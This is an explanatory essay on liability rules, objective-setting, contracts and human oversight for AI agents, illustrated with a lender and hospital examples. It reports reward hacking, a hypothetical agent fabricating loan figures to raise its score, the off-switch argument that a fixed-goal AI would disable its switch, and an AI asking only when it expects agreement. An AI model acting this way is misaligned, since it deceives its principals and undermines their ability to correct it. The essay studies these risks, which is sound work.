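The law can place the loss from an AI's mistake on the user, on the organisation that deploys the AI or on its developer. Each rule gives different people a reason to take care. Suppose an AI makes an error in 2% of cases, and each uncaught error costs 1,000. The developer could halve the number of errors at a cost of 4 per case. The user could catch half of those that remain, with effort worth 3 per case. If neither acts, errors cost an average of 20 per case. If both act, the average total is 12, the lowest possible, made up of 4 for the developer's work, 3 for the user's effort and 5 for the remaining errors.

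| Who bears the loss | What happens | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | She checks, but the developer doesn't improve the AI | 13 |
| The developer | It improves the AI, but she doesn't check | 14 |
| Each bears half | Only one of them acts | 13 or 14 |
| The officer if she didn't check, otherwise the developer | Both act | 12 |
| The lender, if it can get both of them to act | Both act | 12 |

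Splitting the loss gives both sides too little reason to take care. Once one side has taken care, the other can prevent only another 5 in losses, and its half of that saving is less than either precaution costs. The fourth rule works better because the officer avoids the loss only by checking, and the developer then bears the loss from anything she misses. Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, compare similar combinations of liability rules for AI producers and users in medicine.

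The fourth rule requires a court to know whether the officer really checked, and checking is easy to fake. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) focuses on the available record when an AI acts as a doctor. Heavy liability for the AI's errors gives the right incentives if the record makes it possible to distinguish them from the effects of the patient's own behaviour and the natural course of the disease. But the developer designs much of that record, including the warnings, and may write the warnings mainly to protect itself.

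Developers may also protect themselves through the advice their AI gives. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a trial covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, offering randomly chosen patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

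The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, since developers could be sued over a harmful medicine, while patients and hospitals pay for unnecessary tests. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. But the trial didn't vary who was liable, and a developer concerned only with safety might also warn patients about antibiotics. The effect on patients is also unclear. Total spending didn't change, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term.

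One advantage of placing the loss on the deploying organisation is that this organisation can influence both of the others. The lender sets its officers' workload and pay, and it can demand a better AI or compensation from the developer. American law sometimes applies *joint and several liability*, under which a victim can collect all the compensation due from any one defendant who is at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loss of 100,000 for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor one 98%. The rich defendant may have to pay 99,000. This rule gives a large lender a strong reason to prevent mistakes to which it contributes only slightly, but it may also keep the lender from using an AI that would do more good than harm. For discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, Colorado chose in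 2026 to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share instead.

### Blame without control

These rules work only if the person who bears the loss can prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that responsibility often falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In the example above, an officer with sixty files a day and no time to check them can't prevent errors. If she bears the loss, errors still cost 20 per case, and neither the lender nor the developer has a reason to reduce them.

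Nguyen and colleagues found that blame does move in this direction. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harm caused with generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27–73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of that blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. (The range is wide because the researchers calculated the shift in several ways.)

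The EU's AI Act tries to give the people who oversee high-risk AI systems some real control over them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also says they should remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

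These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. The leasing federation Leaseurope notes that the listed uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the rules would cover an AI that scores the baker personally but not necessarily one that scores a company she owns.

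Article 14 protects an officer's ability to override the AI, but that ability matters little if she expects to lose her job over an override that goes wrong. Neither article covers how her employer should treat her after such an override.

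## How can an AI's objective be set so that it does what people want?

Bonuses and liability influence a loan officer because she already cares about things like money and her job. An AI works towards whatever objective its developers and users have given it, so the lender has to get that objective right. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this task to drafting a contract. Economists and lawyers have long considered it almost impossible to write a complete one.

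### Why every written objective has gaps

A complete contract would specify what each side must do and receive in every possible situation. Real contracts leave gaps even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting takes effort, and sometimes because they know a court couldn't verify the facts that matter.

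Developers train many AI systems with a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour so that training can make high-scoring behaviour more common. They leave gaps in it for similar reasons, and nobody yet knows how to score some things people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore treat a flawed reward as the normal case rather than an engineering mistake.

In one example, a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase of water stands in the robot's path. The robot knocks the vase over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person paid per box would walk round the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and social norms fill the gap in her contract, but they don't influence the robot, which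 acts only on its reward.

A penalty for breaking vases would fix only this case. A general penalty for disturbing anything in the room would be too strict, because people wouldn't mind a broken vase if the boxes contained equipment that injured patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead propose building AI that can predict what the people around it would condemn and that counts their condemnation against an action.

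AI has made more progress on the first half of this proposal than on the second. A current language model can usually explain why a mover shouldn't break a customer's vase, but being able to explain a norm doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as the cheating experiments in the previous section showed. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen still argue that AI agents have no built-in common sense, values or standards to guide them when their instructions are ambiguous.

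Longer tasks leave more gaps in the instructions for an AI to fill. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which ways of making money are acceptable, when the agent should check with her, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

### When a score replaces the goal

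An omission from the objective does more harm as the AI gets better at raising its score. Suppose the lender's AI agent prepares loan files, and the lender scores it by the number it completes each week. A completed file is worth 100 to the lender, but each file with a false figure costs the lender 1,000, and the score doesn't include that cost.

| What the agent does about a missing figure | Files completed | Files with a false figure | Value to the lender |
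|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the applicant to send it | 60 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Takes it from another document where possible | 80 | 1 | 7,000 |
| Makes up a plausible one | 100 | 20 | −10,000 |

If the agent can only use the first two methods, a higher score means a better result for the lender, so the score would seem to work in early tests. A more capable agent finds the third method, and the worst result then gets the highest score. If the lender adds a penalty for false figures, the agent might raise its score by dropping applicants whose papers are incomplete.

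In 2016, OpenAI rewarded an AI system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, expecting it to learn to race well. Instead, the system learned to circle, hitting targets that earned points, and never finished the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and more recent models do it too. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues that reported several examples from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models apparently intended to subvert the task.

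Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take two possible remedies from economics. One, which follows from the multitask problem, is to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure. A self-driving car rewarded strongly for speed may neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is hard to measure. A weaker reward for speed could therefore produce better driving overall.

The other remedy is to reward broader results, much as an owner might sell a business to its manager so that the manager bears all the consequences of her decisions. A social network could score its photo-tagging AI partly on advertising revenue and bad publicity. This would penalise offensive labels that nobody had thought to forbid. The lender could score its agent on repayments and repeat business over several years. But these results arrive late and depend on many things besides the agent's work, so they provide a weak signal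 for training.

### The right weights in the wrong place

Even if the lender knows exactly how bad each kind of mistake is, training the AI with that weighting can work less well than adjusting its predictions after training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where they counted a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one version with this weighting and another without it, then adjusted the second version's predictions to reflect the weighting. The second version did better even by the weighted measure, in every run and at every stage of training. Adjusting afterwards also did better in a second test, on a standard image-recognition task.

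With the 99-to-1 weights, the network scores best by overstating the risk. It should report 50% for a patient whose real chance of pneumonia is 1%, about 92% for a patient at 10%, and 99% for a patient at 50%. A doctor who follows up every patient with a reported figure above 50% will then make the right choices. But the reported figures for the patients at 10% and 50% are now close, so learning to tell them apart barely improves the network's score. Autor and colleagues conclude that the weights give the right incentive for choosing but weaken the incentive for learning.

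Their results suggest that a lender should train its AI to predict defaults as accurately as possible and apply the 17% cut-off afterwards. This also keeps the lender's judgement separate from the AI's prediction, so the lender can change the cut-off without retraining the AI. Two tasks are too few to show that this is always better, but a lender can easily test both methods on its own data.

### Why an uncertain AI can gain by leaving people a veto

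No written objective is complete, so a developer could design an AI to treat its instructions as evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that such an AI can have a reason to let people stop it. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent them from stopping it. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee does better by disabling its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

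In their game, the AI can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person's answer, or switch itself off. The AI's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain what would benefit her. She knows, and she stops the proposed action if it would make her worse off.

Suppose a lender's AI agent could send new repayment plans tonight to all customers who are behind on their loans. Its instructions suggest an 80% chance that the lender would welcome this, in which case sending the plans is worth +10. There is a 20% chance that the lender would object to treating its customers this way, in which case sending them is worth −20.

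| What the agent does | If the lender would welcome it (80%) | If the lender would object (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Asks a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth twice as much as acting alone, because the judge blocks the plans that would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

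Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Wrong refusals reduce the average payoff by 0.8 × 10 × ε = 8ε, and wrong approvals reduce it by 0.2 × 20 × ε = 4ε. Asking is therefore worth 8 − 12ε, which is more than the 4 from acting without asking only if ε is below one third.

Sometimes a person should not be able to switch an AI off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch.

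*The Off-Switch Game* analyzes the case of imperfect people by assuming that the AI's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people err mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and still finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. The assumption about human error looks doubtful for busy approvers, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

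### What happens when the approver isn't paying attention

Inattentive people make the two kinds of error at very different rates. Let *f* be the share of good actions that the person wrongly refuses, and *m* the share of bad actions that she wrongly approves. Asking is then worth 8(1 − *f*) − 4*m*, which is more than 4 only if

2*f* + *m* < 1

A person who approves everything has *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, so asking her is worth 4, the same as acting alone. If asking causes any delay, the agent does better by acting alone. If she instead approves 93% of requests at random, asking is worth only 3.72, because her refusals mostly block good actions. At those testers' miss rate of about 86%, asking is better than acting alone here only if the person refuses fewer than 7% of good actions.

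In this model, an attentive approver therefore catches some of the agent's mistakes and gives the agent a reason to ask her. If the agent could see from its records that she approves everything, it would have no reason to ask.

The AI also has less reason to ask when bad actions are rarer. If only 1% of actions were unwelcome, acting alone would be worth 9.7 and asking a person who never erred would be worth 9.9, so asking would be better only if the person erred less than about 2% of the time. But if the bad action had a value of −500 instead of −20, asking would be better up to an error rate of about 34%. Letting a person veto rare but very harmful actions, such as deleting customer records, can therefore be useful even if that person is fairly unreliable.

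Instead of relying on these incentives, the lender can set up its payment system so that no money moves without an officer's approval. The incentive to ask matters most when the agent could get around an approval requirement, or when users have turned it off, as many Claude Code users do with its permission requests.

### An AI that is sure of the wrong objective

A major objection to this approach is that it protects people only if the AI recognises that it might be wrong. Suppose the agent is certain that the repayment plans are worth +10, but the lender would hate them. It calculates that acting is worth 10 and that asking the lender, who errs 5% of the time, is worth 9.5. If she refused, it would treat her refusal as one of her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI certain of what a person wants has a reason to defer only if that person never errs, and even then it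 gains nothing by asking.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an AI that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate to it. If people are imperfectly rational, the AI must be uncertain about those preferences to leave its off switch enabled, though uncertainty may not be enough.

Overconfidence can be nearly as bad as certainty. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the lender would welcome the plans at 99%, when the evidence supports only 80%, and the approver errs 10% of the time. The agent values acting at 9.7 and asking at about 8.9, so it acts. At the 80% chance, acting is worth only 4 and asking is worth 6.8.

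Developers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything, because that would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when the AI had more options.

They also acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision about the switch is the AI's only way to learn what she wants. If it had another way, it might disable the switch first, then gather the information and decide for itself.

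The off-switch game also assumes that the AI's goal is to benefit the person. If an agent is instead trained to complete as many files as possible, a veto just lowers its score. The game is therefore an argument for designing AI that meets its assumptions, and doesn't show that existing AI agents have a reason to accept correction.

The lender can't necessarily trust an agent just because it asks a lot of questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider using an AI's willingness to ask as a sign of how well its goals match people's, since an AI with different goals has more to lose from being overruled. But they note that an AI could exploit this by asking only when it expects agreement and going ahead without asking the rest of the time.

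### How closely must the AI's objective match?

People often delegate to someone whose interests differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it makes sense to do this with an AI. Handing over every possible decision requires an almost perfect match. Once the person delegating knew the AI's beliefs and goals, they would have to rank all options as the AI does. Otherwise, there would be some decision they should have kept for themselves.

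Handing over only certain kinds of decision requires much less. If an AI agent puts too much weight on speed, the lender might still let it collect documents, because its efficiency there outweighs the occasional rushed request. But the lender might not let it negotiate with borrowers in difficulty.

Herrmann and colleagues add that an AI agent may face different decisions from the person it replaces, because it can do things she can't. For example, an agent that negotiates with thousands of borrowers at once may be able to manipulate them in ways no officer can. Comparing the agent with officers on the officers' usual cases would miss this risk. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides have consistent beliefs and preferences, which real AI systems often lack. They expect less predictable systems to be harder to delegate to.

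### Limiting what the AI knows

A principal that can't tell whether an AI shares its goals could limit how much the AI decides or how much it knows. Fudenberg and Liang compare these two limits in the June 2026 version of their paper. In their example, a hospital lets an AI choose which patients to treat. Each patient who benefits counts as +1, and each patient who is harmed counts as −1. The AI either shares the hospital's goal completely or does as much harm as it can, and the hospital doesn't know which.

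If their example is scaled up to 36 patients, 16 would benefit and 20 would be harmed. The hospital is cautious, so it gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

| What the AI may do | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 16 patients, with unlimited information | +16 | −16 | −4 |
| Treat 6 patients, with unlimited information | +6 | −6 | −1.5 |
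| Treat 6 patients, with limited information | +6 | −2 | +1 |

The hospital gains little by limiting only the number of treatments. This reduces the possible harm and benefit by the same amount, so a hospital this cautious does best not to use the AI.

In the last row, the hospital also limits the AI's information. The AI may see facts that identify patients who will definitely benefit, but no facts that single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit. A helpful AI can still find six patients who will benefit, but a hostile one can no longer find six who will all be harmed. On average, two of the six it picks will benefit, so the hospital is now better off using the AI.

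Fudenberg and Liang find that this one-sided limit is generally best for a cautious hospital that uses the AI. If most patients in a group wouldn't benefit from treatment, the hospital should allow information that can prove treatment will help and restrict information that can prove it will harm. If most would benefit, it should do the reverse.

They also find that a cautious hospital should rely on the AI only in groups where about half of the patients would benefit. In their example, the shares are 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 7/10 for those aged 40–75 and 1/10 for those over 75. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops relying on the AI first for the oldest group and last for the youngest. Selective automation sends uncertain cases to people instead, because it relies on an honest AI's confidence about each case. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital has to choose before it knows whether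 the AI is honest, and in a group where nine in ten patients wouldn't benefit, it can already do well by treating no one.

In practice, the hospital would have to know how much a piece of information could reveal about patients without knowing what it does reveal. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to work this out. They also leave for future research the case where the AI's goals only partly match the hospital's, which is probably more common.

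Limiting information is also harder with an AI agent than with a risk score. A risk score uses only the data the lender feeds into it, but an agent that can search the web or the company's files may find what the lender left out. The lender would have to restrict the agent's access to those sources, and the agent could then do less of the work the lender wanted it for.

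## Do contracts and assigned roles work on AI agents?

A lender that hires an AI agent to prepare loan files can try to influence either the agent or the company that runs it. The company earns money and pays for computing, so the ordinary economics of contracts applies to it. The agent has no bank account or career, so it is less clear how a reward or an assigned responsibility would affect it.

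### What billing by the token rewards

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) records the public prices of leading AI companies in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere charged businesses that build on their models by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Tokens are easy to count and track the provider's costs. But a provider that earns a margin on every token gains from a longer answer even if it is no better, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen warn that this can make AI agents wordy. Customers also can't always see what they are paying for, because the bill can include internal reasoning and drafts that never reach the user (*Who Pays for Thinking?*, 2026).

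Employers can create the same incentive, and some have ranked their staff by the number of tokens they use. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of supervisor for an AI agent. One tried to use as many tokens as possible, and the other tried to get a correct result at the lowest cost. On a set of software repairs, they succeeded almost equally often (48.8% and 48.2%), but the first used 21,100 tokens per task and the second used 9,400. On the hardest repairs, however, the second succeeded only 25.0% of the time, against 39.8% for the first, probably because it stopped too early. The supervisors were language models told to behave this way, so the simulation estimates the effects of these habits but can't show that a leaderboard would produce them in people.

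Token billing can make sense. Extra computation is sometimes worth its price, and *Who Pays for Thinking?* works out when metered billing gives a better result than a fixed price. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use is so hard to predict that providers would struggle to quote a price in advance.

### Paying the provider for results

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that secretly makes two choices: which model to use and how many tokens to spend. The customer sees only the quality of the work. With *x* tokens, the model's accuracy is

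*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − *e*<sup>−*k*(*x* − *b*)</sup>)

where *M* is the best accuracy the model can reach, *k* is how quickly it gets there, and *b* is the number of tokens it needs before it produces any correct answers. The customer pays the provider a share α of the value of the work, which economists call a *linear contract*. If each token costs the provider *c*, it chooses the model and the number of tokens that maximise α*q*(*x*) − *cx*.

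For any one model, the provider adds tokens until the next one would cost more than it brings in. Accuracy is then *M*(1 − τ/α), where τ = *c*/(*Mk*). Raising the share α increases accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts, until the share reaches a threshold where a better model becomes more profitable. The provider then switches to that model, and accuracy jumps.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small models that anyone can download. On competition mathematics, the smaller of two Llama models could reach 50% accuracy and the larger 82%. They assumed the larger one cost four times as much per token. The table applies their figures to a customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at 1.

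| Provider's share | Model it chooses | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Customer keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 510 | 43% | 37.2 | 3.5 |
| 30% | Smaller | 660 | 47% | 32.8 | 10.8 |
| 37% | Larger | 590 | 71% | 44.5 | 14.2 |
| 50% | Larger | 660 | 74% | 36.8 | 23.6 |

The threshold is about 37%, and the customer does best by paying just enough to reach it. Paying 30% is the worst choice in the table, because the customer pays more and still gets the smaller model.

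At a price of 0.03 per token, by contrast, the provider could run the smaller model for 2,000 tokens, charge 60 and make a profit of 50, while the customer would get work worth 50. Doing the job well, with the larger model and 590 tokens, would earn a profit of only about 6.

Even at the best share, 37%, the customer pays 26 for work that costs the provider 12. A customer who could verify the model and the number of tokens could offer little more than 12, so it may be worth paying for an audit of the provider before designing a clever contract.

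Sreenivas and Larson also had a learning algorithm play the provider, trying models and budgets and seeing what each earned. It switched to the larger Llama model at a share of 41%, and its other thresholds were mostly within 10–15% of the predictions. This is good evidence that the formula describes these models, but weaker evidence about real providers, because they set most of the token costs so that a switch would occur and assumed that checking the work was free.

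Checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes little or no work when the answer is already known, but checking a loan file takes more. That difficulty may be why Gupta found prices tied to outcomes only in customer service, where both sides can observe whether a query was resolved. Intercom's Fin agent, for example, costs $0.99 per resolution. Many AI companies publish no prices, so private contracts may differ, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that in a market with few providers, only powerful customers could negotiate outcome-based prices. A lender that negotiated them would still have to define the outcome carefully, because paying per completed file would reward the provider for an agent that makes up missing figures.

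### Can an AI agent want a reward?

A contract gives the provider a reason to build or choose a better agent. Kolt doubts that rewards and penalties can work on the agent directly, because they rely on self-interest, which an AI may not have. Developers might be able to give an agent a stake in its own finances, but it would then have a reason to put its interests ahead of the user's, which is the conflict that agency law tries to solve.

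Kolt also argues that incentives often target the wrong problem. They are meant to correct bad motivation, such as that of a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which no bonus would fix. This argument was stronger when he made it, in early 2025. As agents get more capable, a larger share of their failures should come from pursuing the wrong thing rather than from inability.

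### Will an agent pay to warn a teammate?

The first argument can be partly tested. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game based on Bengt Holmström's 1982 theory of teams. In that theory, people do too little when each bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only a share of what it produces.

Two AI agents each have to choose one of four options, one of which is dangerous. Only an agent's teammate can find out which one. Before choosing, each agent either answers an easy question, which earns 0.35, or looks up its teammate's dangerous option, which loses 0.10. An agent that looks can post a warning, and then both make their choices. If both look and use the warnings, each ends up with 0.55. If neither looks, each gets 0.35. If only one looks, it loses 0.10 and its teammate gets 0.50. Looking is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that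 is more than 90% sure its teammate will look too.

In a simpler version, a scripted teammate always cooperates, so the agent alone determines whether the team succeeds. Success is worth 1 in total and the agent receives a share α of it. If looking costs *k*, it pays off for the agent when

α > 0.35 + *k*

because the agent also gives up the 0.35 for the easy question. At a cost of 0.10, it needs a share of more than 45%. Below that, looking would still be best for the team. The first column of figures in the table shows how often each model looked anyway.

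| Model | Simple version: looked at its own expense | Full game: looked | Full game: team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 44% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 27% | 0% |

In the simple version of the game, all five models understood the payoffs almost perfectly but acted on them differently. Sol never looked in the 1,395 decisions where looking would have lowered its own payoff, and always looked when it would have raised it. Fable nearly always looked, and often explained that a small private gain didn't justify letting its teammate choose something dangerous. These good intentions were a poor guide to Fable's behaviour in the full game, where it mostly answered the easy question and no team of Fable agents succeeded. More than half of the Fable agents in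 the full game also gave at least one answer in the wrong format.

So stated payoffs change what some models do. This doesn't refute Kolt, because nobody paid these agents anything. The instructions described a payoff and asked the agent to take it into account, and Sol followed them more strictly than Fable did. A stated payoff is another way to write down an objective, and it has the gaps that any written objective has. An agent that follows it exactly will also fail to warn a teammate whenever staying silent has the higher stated payoff.

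Larger teams made the problem worse for some models. Opus looked 90% of the time in a team of two and 15% in a team of ten. The payoffs encourage this, since the whole team fails if one warning is missing. For looking to be worthwhile in a team of ten, an agent would have to be almost 99% sure that each of the other nine would do its part. Sol still looked 96% of the time in teams of ten, but those teams succeeded only 69% of the time.

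Malenfant also tried rewarding results. An automatic method rewrote Muse's instructions to raise its score, and the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100% while the rate of looking fell from 51% to 0.3%. The dangerous option had always been the one with the highest visible value, so the new instructions told the agents to avoid it and take the next best option. When Malenfant made the danger independent of the visible values, success dropped to 12.5%, compared with 89% for Muse under its original instructions. A second method gave credit for looking only when it improved the result in every version of a case, including versions that looked identical but hid a different danger. Muse then always looked and always succeeded, wherever the danger was. A lender that scores its agents only on final results could similarly teach them to avoid common mistakes and stop checking for others.

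### When safety is nobody's job

An agent can also neglect a check because no one is assigned to it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of eight coders and a project manager that divided up the work. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, AI agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and each patient cost $4,000 to treat or $500 to discharge. Catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the software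 built by teams missed more cases than the software built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. With two weaker models, the difference was 5 points or less.

In the second task, a news recommender had to weigh views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

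Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, and neither did telling coders to report concerns to the manager. The table shows the average effect of the other changes across five models, in percentage points of the safety score.

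| Compared with the basic team | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for making sure the finished system met the safety goal, and could change any file. On the sepsis task, adding a lead closed the gap on average, though not for every model. On the recommender, a lead alone did almost nothing, and even the combination recovered only about two thirds of the gap. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams of Claude Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent.

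The researchers attribute the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the complete sepsis software on real data less often than single agents did, noticed fewer of its failures, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. These three behaviours account statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the recommender gap. The safety document hardly affected these behaviours, and seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious in general.

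Software that catches more sepsis scores higher on safety but also spends more. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, but a hospital might not. The hospital could avoid the question by stating in advance which goal takes priority.

### Adding people to the team

None of these team experiments included people. The idea of diffused responsibility comes from research on people, including a 1968 study of bystanders, so a team of people and AI agents may well have the same problem. It is unknown whether the same remedies would work in such a team.

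Suppose five AI agents prepare the baker's file. One reads her bank statements, another estimates her income, and a third drafts the contract. Each may do its part correctly, but the contract may still use an income figure that another agent has since revised. The sepsis results suggest having one agent check the complete file, with permission to correct any part of it. They also suggest that telling every agent to report problems to the officer is a weak safeguard, because agents that look only at their own part won't see this kind of problem.

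If the lender makes the officer the lead instead, she needs enough time to check the file and the power to send back any part of it, or her only role will be to take the blame. Having both an AI lead and the officer might be safest, but an officer who knows that an AI has already checked the file may look less carefully, and the agents may leave more of the checking to her. Nobody has measured either effect in a team like this.

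AI agents can also create subagents to help them. Kolt notes that the law usually lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. A lender could apply the same rule to its AI agents, and require that whoever checks the complete file also sees what the subagents did.

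## How should human attention be divided among AI agents, and when should an agent get more freedom?

An officer who is responsible for several AI agents can't check everything they do. Checking a piece of work is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *q* is the chance that she catches it, *L* is the loss she avoids by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the check. If she has more worthwhile checks than time, she should start with those that save the most per minute. The table uses invented figures, and a minute of her time costs 1.

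| Agent's work | Chance of error | Chance she catches it | Loss avoided | Saved per check | Minutes | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying out a loan | 0.1% | 90% | 50,000 | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Estimating an applicant's income | 5% | 60% | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Negotiating a repayment plan | 2% | 20% | 5,000 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Sending a reminder | 10% | 90% | 5 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

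She should check the payments first, although the agents almost never get them wrong, and leave the reminders alone, although the agents get those wrong most often. Dividing cases by the AI's confidence accounts only for *p*.

The loss a person avoids by checking an agent's work depends on whether anyone could repair the mistake later. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or emailing a customer, than on drafts.

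She is also less likely to catch an error the more she checks, because of approval fatigue. If checking the reminders too made her catch only 80% of the payment errors, each payment check would save 5 less. Even if her time were free, she would need to check more than eleven reminders to make up for that.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why firms send only some problems upwards. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to someone who knows more. Experts' time is scarce, so the firm keeps routine work away from them.

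Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI agents to a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). Fairly basic agents that can work alone take over routine work, and people move towards solving the exceptions. Advanced agents instead solve the hard problems, and more people do routine work. So a loan officer who supervises agents today might later collect facts from applicants and ask an AI about the difficult cases.

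For now, assume the agents do the routine work and the officer handles the exceptions. If each agent handles 200 tasks a day and refers 5% of them to her, she gets 10 referrals a day from each agent. At six minutes per referral, that takes an hour, so she can cover eight agents in an eight-hour day.

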